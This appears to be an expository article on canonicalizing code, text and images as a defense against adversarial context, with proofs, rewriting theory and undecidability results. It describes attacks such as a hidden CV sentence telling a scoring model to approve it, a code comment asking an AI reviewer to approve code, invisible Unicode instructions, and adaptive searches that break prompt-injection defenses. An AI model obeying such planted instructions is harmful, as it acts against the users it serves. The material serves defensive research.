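# Input canonicalization as a defense against adversarial context: what proofs, experiments and deployed systems show

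## What input canonicalization is and what an attacker can change

Canonicalization converts data that can be written in several ways into one standard form. Programmers mostly use it to compare data. For example, two XML documents may list the same attributes in different orders. By sorting the attributes alphabetically, a program can detect that the documents match.

Input canonicalization is a defense that rewrites the text, code and images given to an AI model into a standard form before the model processes them. Much of this material comes from strangers, and some of it is adversarial context, meaning that someone other than the user has shaped it to make the model err or act against the user. If an attack depends on a particular variable name, spelling or pixel value, replacing every such choice with a standard one should remove the attack. The software that does this is called a canonicalizer.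 It is a function that rewrites all the inputs its designer counts as equivalent into a single version, called their normal form.

### One function in four variants

This short Python function computes the cost of an order:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    shipping = 5
    subtotal = price * quantity
    return subtotal + shipping
```

A programmer could rename a variable:

```python
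def order_total(price, quantity):
    zone_fee = 5
    subtotal = price * quantity
    return subtotal + zone_fee
```

Or swap two lines that do not depend on each other:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    subtotal = price * quantity
    shipping = 5
    return subtotal + shipping
```

Or add a comment:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    shipping = 5  # flat rate
    subtotal = price * quantity
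    return subtotal + shipping
```

All of these return the same number for the same order. Now take a canonicalizer with three rules. It deletes comments. It sorts neighboring lines that do not depend on each other, ignoring the names of local variables as it compares them. Then it renames the local variables v0, v1 and so on, in order of appearance. Every version above comes out as this:

```python
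def order_total(price, quantity):
    v0 = 5
    v1 = price * quantity
    return v1 + v0
```

If the canonicalizer had sorted the lines by their full text, `zone_fee` would have come after `subtotal`, and an attacker could have controlled the order of the lines by choosing a name. Sorting is also the riskiest rule, because swapping two lines is safe only if neither uses the other's result, and checking that takes some analysis of the program. The canonicalizer leaves the function's name and parameters unchanged because other code may refer to them.

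Each rule has a counterpart in published systems, which were designed to help models learn rather than to stop attackers. *TransformCode* (2023), a method for turning code into numerical representations, removes all comments and replaces variable names with neutral ones. The code generator in *The impact of lexical and grammatical processing on generating code* (2022) works on text with variables renamed var_0, var_1 and so on, and a later step restores the original names. *Genie* (2019), a tool for building virtual assistants, sorts the interchangeable parts of a command alphabetically.

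In a fourth variant the comment has a different purpose:

```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    shipping = 5
    # [a sentence asking any AI reviewer to approve this code]
    subtotal = price * quantity
    return subtotal + shipping
```

The three-rule canonicalizer deletes that sentence with every other comment. But comments often explain what code is for, and a designer may well want an AI reviewer to see them. A canonicalizer that keeps comments returns this:

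```python
def order_total(price, quantity):
    v0 = 5
    # [a sentence asking any AI reviewer to approve this code]
    v1 = price * quantity
    return v1 + v0
```

Removing the variable names leaves the attack intact because it is in a comment. The comment is a carrier, a part of the input in which an attacker can write freely without changing what the input does. Python's syntax ignores comments, according to the *Lexical analysis* page of the Python documentation, but a language model reads them like any other text. Deleting comments is usually harmless, but the same page notes that one in the first two lines of a file can declare the file's character encoding, and removing it can change how Python reads the rest of the file.

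### What an attacker has to work with

The renamed and reordered variants are the same program to Python, but a model receives different strings, which can be enough to change its answer. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, attacked code2vec, a neural network that reads a function and predicts a name for it. Given a sorting function, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% probability. After the researchers renamed one variable, it predicted "contains" with 99.97%. Renaming is a semantics-preserving transformation, a change to a program's text that leaves its behavior the same. Adding an unused variable is another, and it also produced a wrong label that the researchers had chosen. Across the models they tested, the attack forced a chosen label in up to 89% of attempts. Those networks are tiny by current standards, so the percentages are a poor guide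 to today's models. The toy canonicalizer would not fully stop either attack. The renamed variable was the function's parameter, which the canonicalizer leaves unchanged. It would give the unused variable a neutral name but keep its line.

An attacker can also exploit text encoding, because a person and a machine can read the same file differently. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, contains many letters that look alike. *PEP 672* (Viktorin, 2021), a catalogue of the resulting hazards in Python, shows that "scope" written with a Cyrillic "о" is a separate variable from "scope" in Latin letters, though a reader cannot see the difference. Invisible characters that control text direction can also make half a line of working code look like a comment. Python canonicalizes variable names using a Unicode normal form called NFKC, which converts a superscript n to an ordinary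 n. NFKC does not merge the Cyrillic letter with the Latin one, however, so applying a standard normal form does not settle which look-alikes count as equivalent.

Some characters are invisible on screen. One disused block of Unicode duplicates the basic Latin characters, and almost no font displays it. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) reports that security researchers found leading models following instructions written in this block. In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) hid a second answer inside trivia questions and tested five models, the newest of them GPT-5.2. With no tools and no hint that anything was hidden, the models gave the hidden answer in at most 1.1% of cases. When they could run code and the prompt explained the encoding, the rate reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible combinations. An attacker who controls only a web page or an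 email cannot add that explanation to the prompt, so the high rates measure what models can decode more than what they do unprompted. A filter can strip invisible characters, but Graves warns against removing every zero-width character because Indic scripts and some emoji need them.

An attacker can also change what the input means. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that asks a language model to score CVs, and a candidate whose CV contains a sentence telling the model to approve it. The candidate may hide the sentence from human readers, but the model receives the same words whether or not they are hidden. David C argues that language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, and that a filter for known phrases fails because an attacker can reword the request indefinitely.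 A canonicalizer can do little against this attack, because it is designed to discard differences that do not affect meaning, and the attack depends on what the sentence means.

Whether text counts as form or content depends on what processes it. Python ignores the comment in the fourth variant, but the same comment can affect the model's output. Whoever writes the canonicalizer has to decide whether to define equivalence by what Python executes or by what the model reads.

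### Four ways to rewrite an input

Exact canonicalization gives the strongest guarantee, which is that equivalent inputs always produce identical outputs. In *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues (2020) write the canonicalizer as a function N and the model as a function f, so the model's answer to an input x is f(N(x)). They also train the model on normal forms. N should merge only the programs it must. As they point out, an N that turned every program into the same text would also produce identical outputs, but it would leave the model no information to use. They also note a precedent in network security, where normalizers remove ambiguities from traffic before a monitor inspects it.

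Purification approximately cleans an input, usually with a generative model, to recover something close to the input before an attacker changed it. Two equivalent inputs may produce slightly different outputs, so evidence that purification works has to be statistical.

A paraphrasing defense has a language model reword a text before the target model reads it, in the hope that an attack that depends on exact wording will not survive. Two versions of a text may not produce the same paraphrase, and a faithful paraphrase of a planted instruction is still an instruction. The paraphrasing model also has to read the attacker's text. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) list paraphrasing among the possible mitigations in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, and warn that such methods may be expensive or reduce a model's performance.

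Sanitization removes parts of an input and can guarantee that they are absent. If the part has an exact definition, such as "comment" or "character in this block of Unicode", software can remove every instance. If the definition depends on meaning, as with "anything that looks like an instruction", software can misclassify text, and an attacker can exploit those errors. Real systems mix these methods. The toy canonicalizer's first rule is sanitization, and its other two rules make the result uniform.

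### Attacks and how researchers count them

Prompt injection means planting instructions in material that a model should treat as data. Vassilev and colleagues define the term more broadly, as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt written by someone more trusted. They call the injection direct when the user types the attack, and indirect when a third party puts it in a web page, email or document that the model will later process. The user is often the victim of indirect injection. The CV is an example of the indirect kind. A jailbreak, by contrast, is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions that a model's developer has set.

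A fixed attack is prepared without regard to the defense being tested, often years earlier and for another model. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defense the attacker knows. Which kind a test uses can reverse its result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks on 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defenses had originally reported attack success near zero, but the adaptive attacks broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Against two defenses that change the prompt around the untrusted text, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for AI agents, succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller gap. With one small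 model, the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average, and the best adaptive attack in 41.8%. The two papers differ in defenses, models and search effort, so the sizes of their gaps are not comparable, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often in both.

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies, that such a rate always depends on the model, the attack, the sample of prompts and the judge that decides what counts as success, as well as the defense. They also found that a low rate can mean the model failed to carry out a garbled request, which is a concern for any defense that rewrites inputs.

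For classifiers, researchers more often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly after the attacker has changed them. Wang and colleagues define it strictly. Let S(x) be the set of all variants the attacker can make from an input x with correct label y. A model f is robustly accurate at x if f(x′) = f(x) = y for every x′ in S(x), and robust accuracy is the proportion of inputs for which this holds.

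Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 programs right and an attacker then makes it misclassify 30 of those 90. Robust accuracy under that attack is 60%. The attack success rate is 33% if measured over the 90 programs initially classified correctly, and 30% if measured over all 100. The strict definition of robust accuracy covers every variant in S(x), including those nobody tried, so the true robust accuracy is at most 60%.

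### How a search finds a string that works

Trying variants at random is slow, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with the number of places to change. An attacker who has a copy of the model can use its gradients instead. A gradient shows, for each number that goes into a calculation, whether increasing it slightly would raise or lower the result, and by how much. Training a neural network uses gradients to adjust its weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the prediction for x is from the correct label y. The attack of Yefet and colleagues keeps θ fixed and adjusts x to reduce the loss computed with the attacker's preferred label in place of y.

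An attacker can shift an image's pixel values slightly, but can't change a variable name by a small amount. The attacker's program therefore represents the name as a long row of numbers, one for each name the model knows, with a 1 at the current name and 0 everywhere else. The gradient over that row indicates which replacement name is most likely to help the attack. The program substitutes that name, checks the model's answer, and repeats if necessary.

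Attackers without a copy of the model can still query it. Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that fits most such attacks: propose candidate texts, score them by how the defended model responds, keep the best, and use them to make better proposals. The proposals can come from random changes, a second language model or people, and the score can be based on the model's probabilities or just its visible output. For large language models, they recommend these methods over gradients, which they found unreliable on text. An attack can take many queries. One well-known gradient-guided method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.

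All of these searches need some candidates to score better than others. With the toy canonicalizer in front of the model, every new name for a local variable produces the same text, and so the same score if the model gives consistent answers. Renaming local variables therefore can't guide the search, but changes that the canonicalizer preserves still can. For the toy canonicalizer, these include changes to function names, parameters and the text inside quotation marks.

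### What each kind of evidence can establish

A proof can cover every attacker, including one who knows the defense and has the model's weights. If two inputs have the same normal form, the model receives the same text, so the proof doesn't depend on how the model works internally. This is a considerable advantage because, according to Vassilev and colleagues, formal verification of large neural networks still needs research before it can scale. But a proof covers only the changes included in its definition of equivalence, so a theorem about renaming and reordering doesn't cover changes to comments. A bug in the canonicalizer's code can also void the guarantee in practice.

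One successful attack in an experiment shows that a defense can fail, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, tested its own defense and others with an adaptive attack tool. For most combinations of model and defense, the tool's score stayed at exactly zero, so it had nothing to improve on. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks and limits its claims to fixed ones. Experiments can also measure what a proof usually leaves out, such as how much a defense reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

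Records of deployed systems show how a defense fares against attackers with something to gain, in software that has bugs and old components. SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, is an encouraging example. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers toward database queries that keep commands and data separate. Such records contain only the attacks that somebody noticed, and a year with no recorded attacks may mean that nobody tried. They are most useful for finding faults in how components interact. For example, Python normalizes the names in a program's source code, but Viktorin points out that its `getattr` function, which looks up a name supplied as a string, does not. The same characters can therefore find an attribute when written in source code but miss it when passed to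 `getattr`, and a proof about the normalizer alone would not reveal this.

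## What can be proved when equivalent inputs share one normal form

Wang and colleagues call the scheme f(N(x)) normalize-and-predict. Their proofs apply to programs, images or any other input, as long as the defender can list the changes an attacker may make. The list is a relation R, the set of pairs (x, z) where an attacker can turn input x into input z in one step. For programs, R might contain every pair in which z is x with one variable renamed or one `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop.

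The attacker may take any number of steps, and the final text may look nothing like the original. The notation x →* z means that some sequence of steps, possibly empty, leads from x to z. An attacker who starts from x can submit any z with x →* z, and these inputs make up the set S(x) in the definition of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the canonicalizer, the model's weights and R.

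### One representative per component

R defines a graph with a point for every possible input and an arrow from x to z for every pair (x, z) in R. Two inputs lie in the same weakly connected component if a path connects them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. If R contains renaming, reordering, and adding or deleting comments, all the variants of `order_total` lie in one component.

If N maps every input in a component to the same fixed member of that component, no sequence of allowed changes can alter the model's answer. When an attacker goes from x to z in several steps, each step follows an arrow, and every arrow stays within one component, so x and z are in the same component. Therefore N(x) = N(z), and f(N(x)) = f(N(z)). If f is a language model that samples its answers, two runs may still differ, but every answer has the same probability for x as for z.

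Giving each component a single answer is also the only way to be robust at every input. If a model gives different answers to x and z in the same component, the answer changes between two neighboring points somewhere on the walk from x to z. An arrow joins those two points, so an attacker who starts at the arrow's tail can change the answer in one step.

### The price of merging inputs

The guarantee is that answers are consistent, and a consistent answer can be wrong. If a component contains inputs with different correct labels, a single answer has to be wrong for some of them. Let μ(x) be the probability that an ordinary input is x, and let P(y = l | x) be the probability that the correct label of x is l. The best accuracy that any model can reach behind the canonicalizer is

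```
A* = Σ over components C of [ max over labels l of ( Σ over x in C of μ(x) · P(y = l | x) ) ]
```

The inner sum is the probability that an input falls in a given component and has a given label. The maximum selects the component's most common label, and the outer sum adds the resulting probabilities over all components. Since no allowed change to an input can alter such a model's answer, A* is both its best ordinary accuracy and its best robust accuracy. One version of the paper defines its symbol for P(y = l | x) as the probability that x does *not* have label l. That must be a misprint, because the maximum would then select the least common label.

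Equivalent inputs can have different labels because a detail with no effect on behavior may still be informative. Wang and colleagues give the example of a malware detector that reads only certain features of a file. Some zip tools have the same features as ransomware, so their makers agree to add a secret, meaningless pattern to distinguish them. Suppose 30% of all files have the ambiguous features without the pattern, and nine in ten of these are ransomware. Another 20% have the pattern, and all are zip tools. A model that uses the pattern classifies 27 + 20 = 47 of these 50 percentage points correctly. If the canonicalizer removes the pattern, the merged component contains 27 points of ransomware and 23 of zip tools, so the best the model can do is label them all ransomware and get 27 points right. The defender loses 20 points of accuracy, but would have kept them only until ransomware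 authors learned to copy the pattern.

The same calculation works for any two components A and B. Let a(l) be the probability that an input falls in A and has label l, and define b(l) likewise for B. The two components contribute max a(l) + max b(l) to the best achievable accuracy when they are separate. Merging them forces one label to serve for both, so their contribution becomes max (a(l) + b(l)). This is never larger than the separate contribution, and it is equal only if some label is the most common in both components. Adding a change to R therefore never raises the best achievable accuracy and may lower it, which gives a designer reason to leave some equivalences out. When Wang and colleagues built a canonicalizer for a model that identifies a program's author, they left variable names alone, partly because names are such good evidence of who wrote the code.

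Merging can also make a task easier to learn. Wang and colleagues prove this with a small example about programs that may call five functions p, p′, q, r and s, where p and p′ are interchangeable. The correct label is 1 if a program calls q and r, or q and at least one of p and p′, or r and s and at least one of p and p′. Otherwise it is 0. A linear model gives each function a weight, adds the weights of the functions called, and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold t. Using each function's name for its weight, a model that is always right must satisfy these four conditions:

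- q + s < t, because calling only q and s gives label 0
- q + p′ > t, because calling q and p′ gives label 1
- r + p + p′ < t, because calling r, p and p′ without s gives label 0
- r + s + p > t, because calling r, s and p gives label 1

The top two conditions imply that p′ is greater than s, and the bottom two imply that it is less, so no linear model can classify every case correctly. If a canonicalizer replaces p and p′ with one feature, a linear model can do so with a threshold of 1 and weights of 0.4 for that feature, 0.7 for q, 0.5 for r and 0.2 for s.

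### Changes that cannot be undone

Merging a whole component can be wasteful if some changes work in only one direction. Wang and colleagues give an example with three inputs, where an attacker can turn x into z₁ or z₂ but can't turn either into anything else. In code, x might be an unfinished function, and z₁ and z₂ two ways of completing it for different purposes. The probabilities are 0.02 for x and 0.49 each for z₁ and z₂, and z₁ and z₂ have different labels.

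All three inputs lie in one component, so a classifier must give them the same answer if the canonicalizer maps each component to one normal form. The paper gives 0.49 as the best accuracy in that case, which is correct only if x has a third label. If x has the same label as z₁ or z₂, the best single answer is right with probability 0.02 + 0.49 = 0.51.

Both figures are far below what a model can achieve without the canonicalizer. A model that labels z₁ and z₂ correctly has a robust accuracy of 0.98, because an attacker who starts from either one cannot move to any other input. It fails only at x. Protecting x would require giving z₁ and z₂ the same label, which would lose 0.49 of robust accuracy to gain at most 0.02.

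In the 2022 conference version of *Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries*, Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues therefore merge fewer inputs. Their canonicalizer treats x and z as equivalent only if x →* z and z →* x, and they call a set of such inputs an equivalence group. In the three-input example, each input is its own group, so no inputs merge.

They prove that merging these groups never lowers the best achievable robust accuracy. Suppose a model f has the highest possible robust accuracy but gives mixed answers within some groups. For each mixed group, we can choose one member's answer and give it to all the others. If the attacker can reach a mixed group from some input, f already fails on that input, because the attacker can reach every member of the group, including one with a wrong answer. For any other input, the answers within the attacker's reach haven't changed. The new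 model is therefore at least as robustly accurate as f, and because it gives each group a single answer, adding the canonicalizer doesn't change its answers.

This canonicalizer gives no protection against one-way changes. For those, Wang and colleagues use adversarial training, in which they attack the model as it trains and teach it the correct answers to the attacked inputs. In their malware example, an attacker can swap a call to a Windows function for an equivalent call and swap it back, so the canonicalizer merges these variants. The attacker can also add unneeded calls but, by assumption, can't remove any, so the model must learn to handle additions. Canonicalizing first makes this training easier. A program with n calls, each with k interchangeable versions, has kⁿ variants, and the canonicalizer reduces them to one.

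If R is reversible, meaning that x →* z always implies z →* x, the components and the equivalence groups are the same sets. One representative per component then protects every input, and Wang and colleagues prove that the best robust accuracy with the canonicalizer equals the best that adversarial training could reach. The theorem compares the best possible classifiers under each method, so it does not show which method will do better with limited data and computing time. Wang and colleagues also argue that semantics-preserving changes to programs are reversible by default, since if x behaves like z then z behaves like x. This holds for equivalence of behavior, but a particular attacker's tools may still work in only one direction, as in the malware example.

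Adversarial training against the worst case also requires a hard computation, finding the most damaging variant of each input. Wang and colleagues prove that this is PSPACE-hard for an arbitrary relation, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. For reversible relations, they argue, finding a normal form is no harder than finding that variant. All members of a component can reach the same inputs, so they share a most damaging variant, which the canonicalizer could return as the normal form. The argument needs a small repair because the most damaging variant depends on the correct label, which a deployed system doesn't know. The canonicalizer can instead use one label, chosen in advance, for every input.

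### Sorting and renaming

In practice a component has far too many members for a canonicalizer to list them and pick one. It has to compute the normal form directly from the input, usually by applying rules. Rules that look sensible one at a time can fail in combination. Consider this program:

```python
x = 1
y = 2
return x - y
```

The attacker may rename the variables and swap the two assignments. An obvious canonicalizer sorts the assignments by their text and then renames the variables in order of first use. Another does the renaming first. Both fail:

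| Program submitted | Sort by text, then rename | Rename, then sort by text |
|---|---|---|
| `x = 1; y = 2; return x - y` | `v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 - v1` | `v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 - v1` |
| `z = 1; y = 2; return z - y` | `v0 = 2; v1 = 1; return v1 - v0` | `v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 - v1` |
| `y = 2; x = 1; return x - y` | `v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 - v1` | `v0 = 2; v1 = 1; return v1 - v0` |

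If sorting comes first, the attacker's names decide the result, as they would have with `zone_fee`. If renaming comes first, the new names follow the order of the lines and the sort keeps that order, so the attacker's line order decides the result. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because both leave `v0 = 2; v1 = 1; return v1 - v0` unchanged. In a program with ten independent assignments of different values, an attacker could choose among 10! = 3,628,800 outputs.

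The toy canonicalizer avoids this problem by sorting by a key that contains no names. If a blank replaces each variable, the keys are `_ = 1` and `_ = 2`. Renaming and swapping don't change which key comes first, so all three programs become `v0 = 1; v1 = 2; return v0 - v1`.

Two lines can have the same key, however. In `x = 1; y = 1; return x - y`, both keys are `_ = 1`. If the canonicalizer leaves tied lines in the order they arrived, the attacker can again choose whether the last line becomes `return v0 - v1` or `return v1 - v0`. The canonicalizer can break this tie by looking at how the program uses the variables, for example by putting the one to the left of the minus sign first. If the program never uses either variable again, the tie is harmless, because both orders give the same text after renaming. A variable's uses may themselves be tied, and then the canonicalizer has to look at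 the uses of those uses, and so on.

The web standards body W3C has standardized a solution to the same problem for graphs of linked data. *RDF Dataset Canonicalization* (Longley, 2024) describes an algorithm for graphs in which some nodes have only arbitrary local labels, much like local variables. For each such node, the algorithm computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the statements that mention it. If no other node has the same hash, the node receives its standard label. Otherwise the algorithm follows the connections further through the graph until it can settle the order. Two datasets get the same result exactly when they differ only in these labels. However, the task includes the graph isomorphism problem, which is believed to be hard in the worst case, and an attacker can construct a dataset that takes an unreasonable time to process. Longley suggests that software treat such a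 dataset as an attack and abort. An AI system could also refuse the input, although the attacker could then use such inputs to block a task.

### Termination and confluence

Rewriting theory gives general conditions under which a set of rules produces normal forms. *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) defines a rewriting system as a set of objects with a relation →, where a → b means that one application of a rule turns a into b. An object is irreducible if no rule applies to it. A canonicalizer must reduce every input to an irreducible text, and all equivalent inputs to the same one.

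A system terminates if no sequence of rewrites goes on forever. The usual proof assigns each object a non-negative integer and shows that every rewrite lowers it. For example, a rule that swaps two independent neighboring lines only if their keys are out of order terminates, because each swap reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by one. Without that condition, the rule could swap the same two lines back and forth forever.

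Termination alone does not make the result unique. The toy canonicalizer's sorting rule, if it works by swapping neighbors in this way, fails on this program:

```python
p = 3
r = 2
q = 1 - p
```

The keys are `_ = 3`, `_ = 2` and `_ = 1 - _`. The line for `q` uses `p`, so it must stay below the line for `p`, while the line for `r` can go anywhere. Swapping the top two lines gives the order r, p, q. Swapping the bottom two gives p, q, r. Both results are irreducible, because the only neighbors out of order in each are p and q, which can't be swapped. An attacker can submit either version, and the canonicalizer will leave its lines in the same order.

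The missing property is confluence. A system is confluent if, whenever a can be rewritten to both b and c, by any number of steps, b and c can both be rewritten to some d. Confluence handles an attacker who applies the rules backward as well as forward. The attacker's path between two equivalent texts can have peaks, where two rewrites lead away from the same text, and valleys, where two rewrites lead to the same text. Confluence allows each peak to be replaced with a valley. Repeating this leaves a single valley, so the two texts can be rewritten to a common one. If the system also terminates, equivalent texts end at the same irreducible text, because two different irreducible texts cannot be rewritten to a common one. The sets of equivalent texts are exactly the weakly connected components of the rewriting graph, so a terminating and confluent system computes the one fixed representative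 per component that the robustness proof requires.

### Checking confluence and repairing the rules

Confluence is hard to check directly because the definition covers sequences of rewrites of any length. Newman's lemma, which Max Newman proved in 1942, makes this easier by showing that a terminating system is confluent if it is locally confluent. A system is locally confluent if any two results of a *single* step from the same text can be rewritten to a common text.

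Amadio gives a short proof by induction. Assume that confluence holds at every text that a can be rewritten to in one or more steps. Suppose a leads to c₁ through a first step to b₁, and to c₂ through a first step to b₂. By local confluence, b₁ and b₂ can both reach some text d. Since b₁ leads to both c₁ and d, the assumption implies that c₁ and d can both reach some text d′. Since b₂ leads to c₂ and, through d, to d′, the assumption also implies that c₂ and d′ can both reach some text d″. Both c₁ and c₂ can therefore reach d″, c₁ through d′.

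The induction requires termination, and Amadio shows what can happen without it. Let every whole number i lead to i + 1, every even number also lead to A, and every odd number also lead to B. The system is locally confluent. For instance, 4 leads in one step to either A or 5, and 5 leads through 6 to A. But 4 can also reach B through 5, and A and B are both irreducible, so 4 has two normal forms.

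A single rewriting step can start from infinitely many texts, but local confluence can be checked by looking only at the places where two rules overlap. MLIR's *Operation Canonicalization*, a page in the documentation of a framework for building compilers, recommends rewriting x + x as x * 2, and x + 0 as x. Both rules apply to 0 + 0, where the first gives 0 * 2 and the second gives 0. These two results form a critical pair. With only these two rules, neither result can be rewritten further, so the system isn't confluent. A finite set of rules has finitely many critical pairs. If both members of every pair can be rewritten to a common text, the system is locally confluent, and if it also terminates, it is confluent by Newman's lemma.

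The Knuth-Bendix completion procedure can repair a system that fails this check. For each critical pair that doesn't meet, it adds a rule that rewrites the more complex member as the simpler one. It then checks the overlaps the new rule creates, and continues until none are left. In the example, a text's complexity can be scored as two points for each plus sign and one for each multiplication sign. The text 0 * 2 scores one point and 0 scores none, so the new rule rewrites 0 * 2 as 0. All three rules lower the score, and no unresolved overlaps remain, so the enlarged system terminates and is confluent. (MLIR avoids the problem in practice because it also computes sums and products of constants.) *Abstract Completion, Formalized* (2018) presents proofs, checked by the proof assistant Isabelle, that the procedure is correct.

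Completion can fail on an equation such as a + b = b + a, because neither side is simpler and a rule that rewrote one as the other could keep swapping a and b forever. The procedure itself can also run forever, and for some sets of equations it has to, because no algorithm can decide which texts are equivalent under them. *Twisted right-angled Artin groups* (2024), a mathematics paper, applies completion to problems where it generates infinitely many rules, and reports that these are still almost as useful as a finite set because they follow a clear pattern.

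The three-line program is a case of this. If completion keeps the version whose keys come first in dictionary order, it adds a rule that moves the line for `r` up past the lines for `p` and `q` together. It then needs another rule for programs with two lines like the one for `q`, another for three, and so on. A simple procedure replaces all these rules. The canonicalizer builds its output one line at a time, each time taking the line with the lowest key among those that don't depend on a line not yet output. For the three-line program, this always gives `r`, `p`, `q`. Swapping independent lines never changes which lines depend on which, so if all the keys differ, the attacker's line order has no effect on the output.

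### FastNorm, an approximate canonicalizer

Wang and colleagues built FastNorm, a canonicalizer for C++ programs. It covers 35 of the 42 kinds of change used in an earlier attack on models that identify a program's author. FastNorm keeps applying rules from its list until none would change the program, then returns the result.

The rules are meant to lower a score λ, the sum of 16 counts, such as the number of `for` loops and the number of C-style input and output calls. The attacker can rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop, or a `while` loop as a `for` loop. FastNorm keeps only the rule that removes `for` loops, because the opposite rule would raise the score. Its other rules include replacing character arrays with C++ strings, deleting unused functions and splitting compound `if` conditions into separate statements.

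The score also limits the running time. If the program starts with score s and every rule that changes the program lowers the score by at least ε, the loop ends within s/ε iterations, because the score can't fall below zero. The counts are whole numbers, so ε is 1. If a program's only counted features are three `for` loops and two C-style output calls, FastNorm needs at most five iterations. The paper's definition requires a drop of more than ε, which rules out a drop of exactly 1, but the proof only needs a drop of at least ε.

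The bound also depends on no rule raising one count while lowering another, which needs checking in the code. For example, rewriting a `for` loop as a `while` loop often moves the declaration of the loop variable above the loop, and one of the 16 counts is the number of loop variables declared outside the loop statement. If the software counted that variable after the rewrite, the total would not fall, and the bound would not cover that step.

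The bound proves that FastNorm stops, but not that equivalent programs end up identical. Wang and colleagues define the exact normal form as the lowest-scoring member of a component. This definition assumes that every program has a different score, but a sum of counts gives many programs the same score. If the three-line program is scored by its number of out-of-order pairs, it starts at three, and both r, p, q and p, q, r score two, the lowest possible for this program. Even a perfect search for the minimum would therefore leave two candidates. Wang and colleagues prove no confluence result for FastNorm's rules, and they call its output an approximate normal form. With exact normal forms, an attacker limited to the 35 covered changes could not reduce accuracy at all, but in their tests such an attacker reduced it by four to five percentage points.

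In Wang and colleagues' conference version of FastNorm, every rule has a counterpart that undoes it, so the output is always equivalent to the input, and two programs that aren't equivalent can never come out the same. Its only errors are equivalent programs that come out different. Part of the robustness proof still holds despite these errors. If the canonicalizer turns a component into m different texts, the attacker can choose only among those m, and the model is robust on that component if it gives all of them the same answer. When m is small, a defender could list the texts and test the model on each one, but m is already in the millions if the attacker's variable names decide the order of ten lines.

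Compilers use similar loops. MLIR applies its rules until nothing changes or it reaches a set limit on iterations. Its documentation describes the process as "best-effort", gives no formal definition of the canonical form, and requires the rest of the compiler to work correctly without canonicalization. A missed simplification may make compiled code slower, but in a defense it lets the attacker choose which of several equivalent inputs reaches the model.

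## What undecidable program equivalence rules out and what it leaves possible

FastNorm gives different outputs for some pairs of equivalent programs. Adding rules could reduce the number of such pairs but could never eliminate them all if "equivalent" means that on every input both programs return the same result or both run forever. This follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

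### From a perfect canonicalizer to the halting problem

Suppose that someone writes a canonicalizer N that always finishes and has two properties:

- It preserves behavior: N(P) behaves like P, for every program P.
- It merges equivalent programs: if P and Q behave the same, N(P) and N(Q) are the same text.

Anyone could then test whether two programs P and Q behave the same by comparing N(P) with N(Q). If the texts differ, P and Q behave differently, because N gives the same text to programs that behave the same. If the texts match, P and Q behave the same, because each behaves like the text N produced from it.

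Such a test would also settle whether any program P stops on any input x. Put P and x into the upper of these two functions:

```python
def f(n):
    P(x)
    return 0
```

```python
def f(n):
    while True:
        pass
```

If P runs forever on x, the upper function never reaches its last line, so both functions run forever on every input. If P stops on x, only the lower function runs forever. The two functions therefore have the same normal form exactly when P never stops on x.

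No program can settle that question for every P and x. Suppose `halts(p, x)` always answered correctly, and consider this function:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

When `contrary` runs on its own source code, it loops forever if `halts` predicts that it will stop, and stops if `halts` predicts that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong either way, so `halts` can't exist, and neither can N.

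Restricting N to programs that always stop doesn't help. A function g(n) can run P on x for n steps, then return 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. g always stops, and it is equivalent to a function that always returns 0 if and only if P never stops on x. Finite memory helps only in principle. A simulation of a real computer would eventually finish or repeat an earlier state, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states.

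The theorem rules out a method that decides equivalence for all programs. A tool can still prove that two particular programs are equivalent, as compilers often do.

### Merging too much or too little

Henry Rice generalized Turing's result in 1951. His theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, so equivalent programs either both have such a property or both lack it. An algorithm can decide such a property for all programs only if every program has it or none does. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) states the theorem in this form. The theorem shows what a designer gives up by dropping either of N's two properties.

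Suppose a canonicalizer returns the same text for all equivalent programs but need not preserve their behavior. Let T be any text it sometimes returns. Whether it returns T for a given program depends only on that program's behavior, and running the canonicalizer decides the question. By Rice's theorem, a decidable property of this kind holds for every program or for none. The canonicalizer returns T for at least one program, so it must return T for all of them, which makes it the useless constant function that Wang and colleagues warned about.

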